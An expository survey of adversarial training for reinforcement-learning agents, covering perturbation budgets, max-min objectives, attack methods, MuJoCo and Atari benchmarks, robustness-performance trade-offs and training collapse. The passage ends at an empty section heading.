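# Adversarial training of reinforcement-learning agents: the trade-off between robustness and performance, and training collapse at large perturbation budgets

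## How agents are trained against an adversary, and what the perturbation budget measures

Adversarial training prepares a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, for conditions worse than those it would ordinarily meet. During training, a second program, the adversary, disturbs what the agent observes, what it does or how its environment responds, and the agent has to earn reward despite these disturbances. Agents are trained this way because a small error in a sensor reading can make a neural network act badly, and because an agent that learned in a simulator may meet different friction or weight in the real world.

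Training an agent against an adversary can greatly lower its score when nothing disturbs it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward by running forward. After ordinary training, the agent scored 5,048 points in undisturbed runs. After training against an adversary that sought the worst disturbance, it scored 1,412, about 72% less. However, its worst score across six attacks was 1,079, compared with −213 for the ordinarily trained agent. The experimenter limits the adversary's strength by setting a number called the perturbation budget, written ε. Raising ε protects the agent against larger disturbances, but it also tends to lower the undisturbed score, and past some point the agent may learn nothing at all.

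### The decision problem

The standard model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward r for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. In HalfCheetah, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, and an action is a set of torques on the joints. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with adjustable weights θ computes that probability.

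The agent tries to make its expected return large:

J(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and an agent that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onward under policy π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and the rest:

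V^π(s) = E[ r + γ V^π(s′) ]

Most of the robot experiments use a learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the estimated value of the state and lowers the probability of the others. It clips each change so that no single batch moves the policy far.

Tables of results usually report a simpler measure than J, the total reward per episode averaged over, say, 50 episodes. This average is called the nominal return (or natural or clean return) when nothing disturbs the agent, and a robust return when the agent is under a stated attack. The worst-case robust return is the lowest average across all the attacks tried.

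### Where the adversary acts

Adversarial training changes the objective from a maximum to a max-min:

max over π of ( min over ν of J(π, ν) )

Here ν stands for the adversary's choices. The goal is to find the policy that performs best when each policy faces the most harmful adversary the budget permits. The worst adversary depends on the policy, so every improvement in the agent changes what it must defend against. The budget limits different quantities depending on what the adversary perturbs.

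An adversary on observations leaves the world alone and falsifies the agent's view of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its usual form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary replaces the true state s with a reading ν(s), the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the environment moves on from s. Their illustration is a car with a GPS error: the car stays where it is, but a planner that trusts the reading may steer it into a wall. The reading must lie in a permitted set around the truth,

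B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

which says that no single number in the observation may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once. The allowance renews at every step, and nothing caps the total over an episode.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two budgets for an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions. Both are written α and range from 0 to 1. In the first version, the adversary replaces the agent's action with its own with probability α at each step, which resembles a sudden push. In the second, the adversary blends its action ā into the agent's action a, so the robot executes (1 − α)a + αā. This resembles a steady interfering force, such as extra weight. At α = 0, both versions reduce to the ordinary problem without an adversary.

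An adversary on dynamics lets the agent see the true state and carry out its chosen action, and then makes the environment respond badly. The budget becomes an ambiguity set of possible transition rules around a nominal rule P₀, with an ambiguity radius ρ (many papers write ε here too):

𝒫(ρ) = { P : D( P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a) ) ≤ ρ for every s and a }

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. The agent then maximises the lowest J(π, P) over the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that for a general ambiguity set even finding the worst case of one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. Efficient algorithms exist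 when the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. An adversary can also disturb the dynamics by applying physical force. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), a learned adversary pushes on the robot's feet or torso, and the budget is the size of the force.

These settings overlap. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, point out that a false observation and a tampered action have the same effect, since either one replaces the agent's policy with a worse one. Tessler and colleagues prove that their takeover version is a special case of disturbed dynamics if the ambiguity set covers rewards as well as transitions. But false observations also hide the agent's situation from it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*,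 show that even against an unchanging adversary the agent then faces a partially observable problem, in which remembering past observations can help. The budgets for these settings, ε on sensor readings, α on actions and ρ on transition probabilities, have no common scale, so calling a budget large is meaningless without specifying which kind it is.

A toy problem from Grand-Clément illustrates the max-min problem. From a starting state the agent plays a₁ or a₂, lands in a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0, and returns to the start. Under one possible rule, a₁ always leads to the good state and a₂ to the bad one, and the other rule reverses this. An agent that knows the rule succeeds every time. An agent that must prepare for both rules and has no memory can only play a₁ with some fixed probability x. Its worst-case success rate is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so its best choice is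 x = 1/2, which gives half the return. An agent with memory can choose at random once, see where it lands, and play correctly from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 4.74 for the agent that knows the rule, 2.37 for the one without memory, and 4.29 for the one with memory. Most of the apparent loss from robustness in this example is therefore due to the lack of memory, though memory helps only because the adversary must choose one rule at the start and keep to it.

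### Two ways of training

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) sorts the methods for handling disturbed observations into two families. In attack-driven training, the agent learns from episodes in which an adversary disturbs its observations. Regularisation-based training uses episodes without an adversary and adds a penalty to the learning objective.

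One example of attack-driven training is ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. Each round begins with the adversary's network frozen. The agent plays a batch of episodes, seeing only the falsified readings, and PPO updates it from the rewards it earned. Then the agent is frozen and the adversary is trained. At each step the adversary sees the true state and proposes a shift in the reading, the program trims the shift to fit within ε, and the agent acts on the result. The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so a PPO update makes it better at lowering this agent's reward. Because the frozen agent is part of the environment, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in this half of the round. Pinto and colleagues had earlier used the same alternation with an adversary that applied forces instead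 of falsifying readings. An older variant that needs less computation has no learned adversary and computes a new disturbance at each training step from the derivatives of the agent's own value estimate.

In a round of regularisation-based training no adversary touches the episodes. The agent plays a normal batch. For each state it visited, the algorithm asks how much the policy's output could change if the reading moved anywhere within B(s), and answers either by searching for the worst reading or by computing a guaranteed upper limit. The update then minimises

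L = L_RL + λ · (average over visited states of the largest change in π within B(s))

where L_RL is the usual learning loss. Published regularisers, such as SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR, differ in what exactly they put in the second term. The reasoning behind this form of the penalty is that if no permitted reading can change the agent's action much, no permitted reading can cost it much return, and Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of that kind in 2020. These methods have two dials where attack-driven training has one. The budget ε says how far a reading may move, and the weight λ says how much the learner should care. A policy can therefore lose nominal return because λ is too high at a perfectly modest ε. In their favour, as Andam and colleagues note, they need no extra episodes for an adversary to learn from.

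### Attacks for testing

After training, experimenters freeze the agent and attack it, normally with several methods of very unequal strength. Random noise draws a reading anywhere within the budget. Gradient attacks use derivatives to pick the reading that does most harm at the current step:

- The critic attack looks for a reading that leads to an action of low estimated value.
- The maximal action difference attack (MAD) looks for the reading that changes the action most.
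- The robust Sarsa attack (RS) first learns a value estimate of its own for the frozen agent, and so does not depend on the quality of the agent's.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), common on Atari games, refines a disturbance in repeated small steps.

Learned attackers plan ahead. SA-RL, from the same 2021 paper as ATLA, trains a reinforcement-learning adversary against the frozen agent. In PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, a learned adversary chooses the direction in which to push the agent's behaviour, and a separate calculation finds a perturbed observation that pushes it that way. This split makes the learning problem much smaller when observations are images. Sun and colleagues call step-by-step attacks myopic because they only spoil the current action, while an attacker that plans can lead the agent into a bad state over several steps.

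How robust an agent appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO agent on Ant, a four-legged robot, with ε fixed at 0.15. The agent scored 5,687 with no perturbation, 5,261 under random noise, 4,934 under the critic attack, 1,759 under MAD, 268 under RS, and −872 under the learned attacker. The last score is negative because the robot moved in the wrong direction. Testing with only random noise and the critic attack could have made the agent look nearly robust. Any measured robust return is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case return at that budget, and figures from papers that use different sets of attacks are not directly comparable.

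### The benchmarks and their customary budgets

Most of the evidence comes from four locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each rewards the robot mainly for moving forward, and in Hopper and Walker2d the episode ends when the robot falls, so an untrained agent scores close to zero.

| Task | Robot | Numbers in an observation | Customary ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, moves in a vertical plane | 11 | 0.075 |
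| Walker2d | Two legs, moves in a vertical plane | 17 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | Two legs and a long torso, moves in a vertical plane | 17 | 0.15 |
| Ant | Four legs, moves in three dimensions | 111 | 0.15 |

These budgets apply to normalised observations, which the software has rescaled so that joint angles and velocities have comparable sizes, so an ε of 0.15 is not in units of angle or speed. The same budget also poses a different threat in different tasks, because the adversary can change every coordinate at once and some tasks have more coordinates. The largest total displacement, measured as a straight-line distance, is ε times the square root of the number of coordinates. At an ε of 0.15, this is about 0.62 for HalfCheetah and 1.58 for Ant. The budgets are conventions that later papers copied from earlier ones to compare results, and there are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments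 with DDPG, a different learning algorithm, used 0.2 for Ant and 1.5 for Reacher, a task in which a small arm reaches for a target.

The other common test bed is a set of Atari video games, such as Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, which the agent plays from the screen image. Researchers scale pixel brightness to run from 0 to 1 and state the budget in multiples of 1/255. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual 256-level scale and is invisible to a human player. In the 2020 paper, a PGD attack at 1/255 was enough to change the Pong score of a standard, unprotected deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action, from 21, the largest possible win, to −21, the largest possible loss.

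None of this determines how large a budget a real machine needs. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that earlier methods assume the set of permitted variations is already tuned to the conditions the agent will face. If the set is too wide, the adversary can choose variations that would never occur, and the agent gives up return to guard against them.

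### Three outcomes behind one low score

Pinto and colleagues warned in 2017 that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task. These are separate problems, but later papers often mention them together. Satheesh and colleagues, for instance, write that large budgets can lead to instability and overly conservative policies. A low nominal return can have at least three different causes.

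The objective itself may require a sharp drop in nominal return. In the toy problem, suppose that the agent has no memory and that a₁ normally always leads to the good state, but the ambiguity set allows any probability down to 1 − ρ, with a₂ always the mirror image. When ρ is below one half, the best policy is still to play a₁ every time, which guarantees a success rate of 1 − ρ and loses nothing under normal conditions. Once ρ exceeds one half, choosing between the two actions with equal probability gives a better guarantee, and nominal return drops abruptly to half. A better learning algorithm cannot avoid this drop, because the random policy is optimal for the objective. A policy like this, which the agent learns stably but which sacrifices nominal return to guard against disturbances that may never occur, is usually called over-conservative.

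Learning may also stall at a poor policy although better ones exist at the same budget. Gradient methods such as PPO improve a policy by small steps and stop where no small step helps. The resulting policy, called a first-order stationary policy, is not guaranteed to be good. Li and colleagues explain their HalfCheetah agent's loss of performance this way. Their results show that the loss was avoidable at the budget of 0.15, since four other training methods in the same study each kept more than 4,700 points of nominal return at that budget and also did better in the worst case.

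The third possibility is training collapse, in which return stays near the level of an untrained agent, or falls back to it, and does not recover. When Zhang and colleagues in 2020 used a gradient attack to disturb half of the training steps on Hopper, the agent ended with a nominal return of 174. With every step disturbed it ended with 6, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training. On Walker2d, both agents trained under attack finished below zero, while ordinary training reached 4,620. These agents gained no robustness in return, since they did equally badly under attack. However, some papers measure robustness as the percentage of return that an attack removes, which can make a collapsed agent look robust. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, the agent trained under constant attack had a return of only 141 when it was not being attacked. The strongest attack removed 20% of that, compared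 with about 83% of the ordinary agent's return.

The Hopper and Walker2d agents collapsed at the customary budgets of 0.075 and 0.05. A year later, Zhang and colleagues again trained Hopper agents at 0.075, under a critic-based attack. They reported the agent of median robustness out of 21, and its nominal return was 2,755. The budget was the same, so something else in the training determined whether an agent could hop.

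## What a larger budget costs even a perfect learner

The two-action toy problem showed that a larger budget can lower nominal return even for a learner that always finds the policy with the best worst-case return. Other problems small enough to solve by hand show where this loss comes from and how large it has to be.

### A choice of three routes

An agent chooses once among three options. A risky route gives a reward of 10 but has four exposed steps, and at each one the adversary can end the trip with no reward. A safe route gives 6 and has one exposed step. Staying put gives 1 and has no exposed steps. In this example, the budget ε is the highest probability of failure that the adversary may impose at an exposed step, so it limits how much the adversary can disturb the dynamics. The worst adversary always uses the full budget, so the worst-case expected rewards are 10(1 − ε)⁴, 6(1 − ε)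 and 1.

| ε | Risky route, worst case | Safe route, worst case | Staying put | Best guarantee | Nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 1 | risky | 10 |
| 0.10 | 6.56 | 5.40 | 1 | risky | 10 |
| 0.15 | 5.22 | 5.10 | 1 | risky | 10 |
| 0.16 | 4.98 | 5.04 | 1 | safe | 6 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 3.00 | 1 | safe | 6 |
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1 | stay | 1 |

The risky and safe routes tie when (1 − ε)³ = 0.6, at an ε of about 0.157. The safe route and staying put tie when 6(1 − ε) = 1, at about 0.83. Nominal return falls from 10 to 6 at the first budget and from 6 to 1 at the second, and is constant everywhere else. Raising ε from 0.15 to 0.16 therefore lowers nominal return by 40%, while raising it from 0.16 to 0.8 has no effect.

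When the agent first switches to the safe route, at ε = 0.16, it gives up 4 points of nominal return to raise its guarantee by only 0.06. Even at ε ≈ 0.47, where the safe route has its largest advantage, the guarantee rises by only 2.4. Whether that gain justifies losing 4 points depends on how often attacks occur, which the max-min objective does not include.

### Disturbances that are free to strike everywhere

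The fourth power in the risky route's value comes from the assumption that the adversary can disturb each step fully, whatever it has done at the others. Researchers call an ambiguity set with this property rectangular. Suppose instead that the failure probabilities along a route can add up to at most ε. Any single step can still fail with probability ε, but the adversary then cannot disturb the others. It does the most harm by putting all of ε on one step, which gives the risky route a worst-case value of 10(1 − ε), always higher than the safe route's 6(1 − ε). The agent now keeps the risky route, and its nominal return of 10, until ε reaches 0.9.

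Real uncertainty is often linked in this way. If a simulator has the wrong floor friction, for example, the error is usually the same at every step. A rectangular set around that simulator also includes worlds where the floor becomes slippery under whichever foot the robot is relying on, which no single friction value could produce.

Researchers accept this pessimism because independence keeps the computation manageable. It splits the problem into one small game per state, which an algorithm can solve by working backwards from the end. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), Xu and Mannor wrote that they knew of no paper on robust decision processes that did not assume some form of independence.

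*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes attacks weak enough to leave part of the return achievable, illustrates this result with a grid world. A goal in one corner gives a reward, and certain cells end the episode with a penalty of 1. Ordinary value iteration, which computes the best policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation, finds a path to the goal. Robust value iteration with a rather large ambiguity set avoids that path altogether. The paper also describes an agent that can cross a narrow bridge. If there is a slightly longer way round, a robust agent should take it, and training with strong attacks near the bridge teaches it to. But attacks of the same strength make the task impossible for any policy, however long it is trained, when the bridge is the only way across.

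Independence is sometimes realistic, since an attacker who has broken into a sensor can choose a new false reading at every step. Even when it isn't, a guarantee against a rectangular set still holds for any linked set inside it, but the guarantee is lower than it needs to be.

### Computing the whole trade-off

A max-min policy sits at one end of a range of possible compromises, and Xu and Mannor set out to compute the rest. They give each policy two scores, its nominal return P(π) and its worst-case return R(π), and maximise

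λ P(π) + (1 − λ) R(π)

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. A policy is efficient if no other policy does better on one score without doing worse on the other. They show that every efficient policy maximises this sum for some λ, and that any maximiser with λ strictly between 0 and 1 is efficient. In the route example at ε = 0.3, the risky route guarantees 2.4 and the safe one 4.2, so an agent that gives nominal return more than about 31% of the weight should stay on the risky route. Put differently, the safe route pays only if the worst attack comes on more than about 69% of trips.

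If only the rewards are uncertain, and the uncertainty in each state is independent of the others, the problem becomes a linear programme with one changing parameter. A variant of the simplex method can solve it for all the weights in one pass. Xu and Mannor applied this to a machine whose running costs become higher and less certain as it wears. Planning purely for the nominal costs gave an expected total of about 16.8 and a worst case of about 29.3. Planning purely for the worst case gave 18.8 and 25.7, which raised the nominal cost by about 12% and lowered the worst case by about 12%. A curve of compromises lay between the two.

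Uncertain transitions are harder, as their example shows. A start state leads with equal probability to s₂ or s₃. From s₃ the agent always reaches s₅, where it chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays 8 under the nominal rule and 4 in the worst case. From s₂ the agent skips s₅ and receives 10 under the nominal rule, and it reaches s₅ only under the worst-case rule. If both scores have equal weight, an agent that came through s₃ should gamble, since 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that came through s₂ should take the certain 5, because it can only have reached s₅ under the worst-case rule, which makes the gamble pay 4. The right action in s₅ depends on the route there, so the best compromise needs memory, and computing it may be intractable in general.

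### Linear control, where the cost is gradual

Nominal return fell in steps because the agent had only three options. An agent that can adjust its action by any amount need not jump. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, worked out the price of robustness for a standard problem in control engineering, in which the next state is a linear function of the state x and the action u, and the agent pays a quadratic cost at each step:

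x′ = A x + B u + w + δ,  cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Here w is random noise and δ is the adversary's push. The budget ε limits the average squared size of δ over time, so the adversary can push less in calm moments and harder in critical ones. Without an adversary, the best controller is u = K*x, where K* is a fixed matrix.

The method for finding the robust controller first replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty of g² for each unit of squared disturbance. A matrix equation then gives both the best controller and the adversary's best disturbance at that penalty. A search over g finds the penalty at which the adversary uses a budget of ε on average. A higher penalty corresponds to a smaller budget.

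Using a controller K instead of K* adds a nominal cost that grows with the square of the difference between them. The robust controller differs from K* by an amount of order 1/g², so robustness adds a nominal cost of order 1/g⁴. For small budgets, the adversary's average power is also of order 1/g⁴, so the added cost is proportional to ε, and therefore to the square of the disturbance's size. A little robustness thus adds very little nominal cost here, and halving the disturbance cuts the added cost to a quarter.

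How quickly the performance loss grows with the budget depends on the system being controlled. Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that grows as the system becomes harder to steer in its least controllable direction. Their lower bound, which no choice of controller can beat, holds once g is large enough and grows with how strongly disturbances build up under the ordinary controller. They tested the pattern on a system with a position and a velocity in which the action changes only the velocity. When they weakened the link from velocity to position, the trade-off curve for budgets from 0 to 0.1 shifted towards worse performance and widened. The trade-off was milder in a simplified model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed control, where the robust controller did almost as well as the ordinary one under pure random noise and better when the noise had a slowly drifting average.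 *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends the analysis to controllers that do not see the full state, for which poor controllability and poor measurements compound each other.

### When two situations look the same

False observations do damage differently, by making different states look the same. Suppose a walking robot must lift its foot high at one position and keep it low at another, and the readings for the two positions differ by d in one coordinate only. Once ε reaches d/2, the adversary can report the midpoint between the two readings at both positions. A policy without memory then lifts the foot high with the same probability p at both. It is wrong with probability 1 − p at the first position and p at the second, so at one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

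This lowers the guarantee, but not yet the nominal return. If these are the only two positions and ε is still below d, a reading that exactly matches either position must be true, so the agent can act correctly on it and gamble only on the ambiguous readings in between. At ε = d the adversary can report either position as the other, and the best guarantee then requires the agent to ignore its readings and always gamble. This halves the nominal success rate, whereas the guarantee had already halved at ε = d/2.

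Memory helps if the agent's history distinguishes the two positions. If earlier readings place the robot near the first position and it has not had time to reach the second, the agent can rule out the second whatever the current reading is. To defeat this, the adversary has to make two whole histories look alike, which it can do only if their true states stay within 2ε of each other at every step. The agent then has only the effects of its own actions to tell the positions apart, and these are sometimes enough.

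### The three-state counterexample

Zhang and colleagues proved theorems about this kind of confusion in their 2020 paper. Two of them imply that evaluating a fixed policy is no harder in principle than usual, although difficulties arise when the policy can change as well. If the adversary is also fixed, it and the policy combine into a single policy, and the ordinary Bellman equation gives its value. For the worst adversary, a similar equation holds with a minimum over the permitted readings, and applying it repeatedly converges to the policy's value against that adversary.

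Their counterexample has three states in a ring, S₁ → S₂ → S₃ → S₁, and two actions, stay and move on. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving in S₁ or staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy without an adversary moves out of S₁ and stays in S₂ or S₃, for a return of 100 from any state. If the adversary can report any state as any other, it can show the agent S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃. The agent then stays in S₁ and moves out of S₂ and S₃, so its return is 0.

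| Policy | Worst-case value from S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Of the eight deterministic policies, six stay on some readings and move on others, and these earn 0 for the same reason as the ordinary optimum. The other two, always staying and always moving, each do worse than the coin toss in at least one state. So no deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss in every state, whereas in an ordinary decision process there is always one that does at least as well as any random policy.

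Zhang and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy, one that is best from every state at once, may not exist. A value of 100 from S₂ requires the agent to stay every time, whatever it reads, which gives it a value of 0 from S₁. An agent that ignores its readings and moves one time in ten has values of about 61, 66 and 63, better than the coin toss from all three states. Moving even more rarely raises the value from S₂ but eventually lowers it from S₁, so the designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

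The drop from 100 to somewhere in the sixties again comes mostly from having no memory. Suppose the agent sees its rewards and remembers them. It moves once. If that earns a reward, it was in S₁ and is now in S₂, where it stays. If not, it tries staying, and if that earns a reward, it is in S₃ and keeps staying. Otherwise it is in S₁, so it moves once more and then stays. This agent misses at most two rewards and has a value of at least 98 from every state, even though its readings are useless. But it needs to see its rewards or know where it started, and a deployed robot may be able to do neither.

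Zhang and colleagues also limit how much the worst adversary can take from a given policy. The loss, from any state, is at most

C · (largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all s and permitted ŝ)

with C = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. The total variation distance between two policies' outputs is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. The limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about 19,800, while no policy has more than 100 to lose, so the inequality is informative only if no permitted reading shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. It also has no bearing on whether the policy is any good. The coin toss satisfies it perfectly.

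### When the robust policy is the ordinary one

In the counterexample, every permitted false reading mattered because each reading could stand for a state that needed the opposite action. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the opposite case. Its consistency assumption is that, for every state s, every reading within ε of s has the same best action as s itself under Q*, where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If this assumption holds, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy, so robustness does not reduce nominal return.

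The adversary may always leave the reading unchanged, so a policy's worst-case return can't exceed its return in undisturbed conditions (its nominal return). The ordinary optimum has the highest nominal return of any policy. Under the assumption, it also chooses the same action whichever permitted reading the adversary shows it, so its worst-case return equals its nominal return. No other policy can therefore have a higher worst-case or nominal return.

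Li and colleagues argue that ordinary agents are fragile because an agent can be very close to the optimum on average and still have a mistake within reach of almost every state. Its value estimate can be wrong only in small regions, but these can be scattered so densely that one nearly always lies within ε. The agent seldom enters these regions in undisturbed play, but an adversary can push it into one. They prove that such estimates exist in an example problem for any small average error, and that limiting the largest error instead removes most of the vulnerability. Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on the worst error within the budget. On RoadRunner with a budget of 1/255, a deep Q-network trained on average error scored 43,795 undisturbed and 0 under a PGD attack, while CAR-DQN scored 49,500 and 48,230.

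This counters the idea that robustness must always reduce performance, but only to the extent that the assumption holds, which becomes less likely as ε grows.

### How the assumption fares as ε grows

Taken literally, the consistency assumption is very strong. If the states form one connected region, a chain of states, each less than ε from the next, connects any two of them. The best action cannot change between neighbors in the chain, so it must be the same in every state. A task that needs different actions in different states can therefore satisfy the assumption only if those states lie in separate clusters more than ε apart. Atari screens plausibly form such clusters at small budgets, since moving a sprite by one pixel usually changes some pixels by far more than one brightness step. Joint angles and velocities vary continuously, so states described by them do not form such clusters.

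Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, replace the assumption with a restriction on the adversary, which may choose only readings that leave the best action unchanged. The alignment then follows for any ε. A real attacker has no such restriction, so the result's practical reach depends on how many states have a reading within the budget that changes the best action. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that all such states lie within ε of a tie, where two actions are equally good, or of a jump in Q* at which the best action changes. They argue that these states are rare, with a total volume of order εᵈ in a state space of d dimensions.

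That estimate is too favourable for most tasks. The 2024 paper's corollary gives the εᵈ bound only for a finite number of tied states. If Q* is continuous, any path from a region where one action is best to a region where another is best must cross a tie. In two or more dimensions, a finite number of points cannot block every such path, so the ties form a surface. In a cube with sides of length 1, where the best action depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half, the states within ε of the dividing surface make up 2ε of the volume in any number of dimensions. With ε = 0.15, that is 30%. In 17 dimensions, as in HalfCheetah's observations, the states within the same distance of a single tied point would make up about a billionth of the volume.

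Near a tie, though, the wrong action is almost as good as the right one. If Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance, an agent that acts on a reading ε away loses at most 2Lε by that action, and at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) over the whole future. The 2025 paper's convergence result for smooth environments has a similar error term, proportional to ε. So where values change gently, a larger budget weakens the alignment gradually. At a jump, such as the edge of a drop, no finite L exists, and one false reading can make the agent lose everything. Schott and colleagues' bridge is such a place, and an agent that has to cross it faces this risk even though the bridge's area is small.

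The proofs also assume a finite set of actions. A robot's torques are continuous, and the best torque generally changes whenever the state does, as K*x does in linear control. Exact alignment then fails at any ε above zero, although for small budgets the loss in performance may be as slight as it was in linear control.

Li and colleagues trained agents on RoadRunner at three budgets, then attacked each agent with PGD at the strength it was trained for. The table compares CAR-DQN with the Radial regulariser.

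| Training ε | CAR-DQN, nominal | CAR-DQN, attacked | Radial, nominal | Radial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 46,224 | 45,990 |
| 3/255 | 47,348 | 43,578 | 34,656 | 35,082 |
| 5/255 | 42,545 | 39,235 | 35,160 | 34,826 |

At 1/255, CAR-DQN's nominal return and its return under attack agree, as the theory predicts. At 5/255, its nominal return is 14% lower, and the attack reduces it by a further 8%. Radial loses about a quarter of its nominal return between 1/255 and 3/255. Much of that loss is due to the method, since CAR-DQN avoids it. It is harder to tell whether any policy could avoid CAR-DQN's own smaller loss at 5/255. In their later study of policy optimisation, Li and colleagues found that gradient training often fails to reach a policy that is best by both measures, even where one exists.

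## How strong attacks remove the learning signal and destabilise joint training

An adversary can stop an agent from learning a task even when a good policy exists. A reinforcement-learning agent improves by trying actions and repeating those that worked, so it needs some attempts to go better than others. If attacks make nearly every attempt fail in the same way, the agent has little to repeat. If the adversary is learning too, the agent must also adapt to attacks that change during training.

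### Small errors over a long episode

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a single bad step ends it, and the agent earns a reward only for finishing. An agent that acts acceptably with probability 0.99 at each step finishes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If an attack lowers the probability per step to 0.9, the agent finishes with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The table shows how many successes such agents would have in 2 million steps, the training length Zhang and colleagues used for Hopper in 2020.

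| Chance of an acceptable step | Chance of finishing | Successes in 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | about 11,500 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | about 600 |
| 0.90 | 0.00003 | about 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.0000000002 | almost certainly none |

At 0.9, the agent succeeds about five times in 200,000 attempts. If it improved to 0.91, it would succeed about 14 times in the same amount of training. PPO updates the policy after each batch of a few thousand steps, and nearly every batch would contain no success either way, so the algorithm could not detect the improvement.

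Learning is easier in locomotion tasks because they give a reward at every step. An agent with a 0.9 chance of staying upright at each step takes about 10 steps before it falls, and one with a 0.91 chance takes about 11, so the agent can learn from small improvements. But at 0.9 only about one episode in 200 lasts 50 steps, so the agent gets almost no practice at running, where most of the reward is. The calculation ignores that real robots can recover from a stumble, but a new agent hasn't learned to do that yet.

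A given attack hinders learning most when the agent is a beginner. Suppose a task requires 100 acceptable steps in a row, and the attack spoils 2% of the steps that would otherwise have been acceptable. This multiplies any agent's chance of finishing by 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A skilled agent, whose steps are each acceptable with probability 0.999, drops from finishing 90% of its attempts to 12%, and still has plenty of successes to learn from. A beginner, with a probability of 0.95 per step, drops from one success in 170 attempts to one in about 1,300.

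Schott and colleagues say this compounding makes it hard to choose one attack strength for a whole episode, and add that an agent may get trapped in a poor region of the state space. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, looked for such a region in Walker-Run, a task in which a two-legged robot has to run while a learned adversary pushes it. They sampled 50,000 steps from training and recorded the robot's torso height, uprightness and speed. The states were widely scattered, and many had low height, poor balance and almost no speed, which means the robot was spending much of its training falling over or lying on the ground.

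They then changed when the adversary attacked. One version had an incentive to hold back when the robot was close to falling, another had an incentive to attack harder at those moments, and a third ignored the risk of falling. Over five runs of each, the agent that faced the restrained adversary had the highest and least variable returns. Attacking harder near a fall made training unstable and lowered the final return. All three adversaries were learning, so a changing opponent alone can't explain the difference. The result fits the idea that a robot learns little from attacks when it is already falling.

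### Early attempts to train under attack

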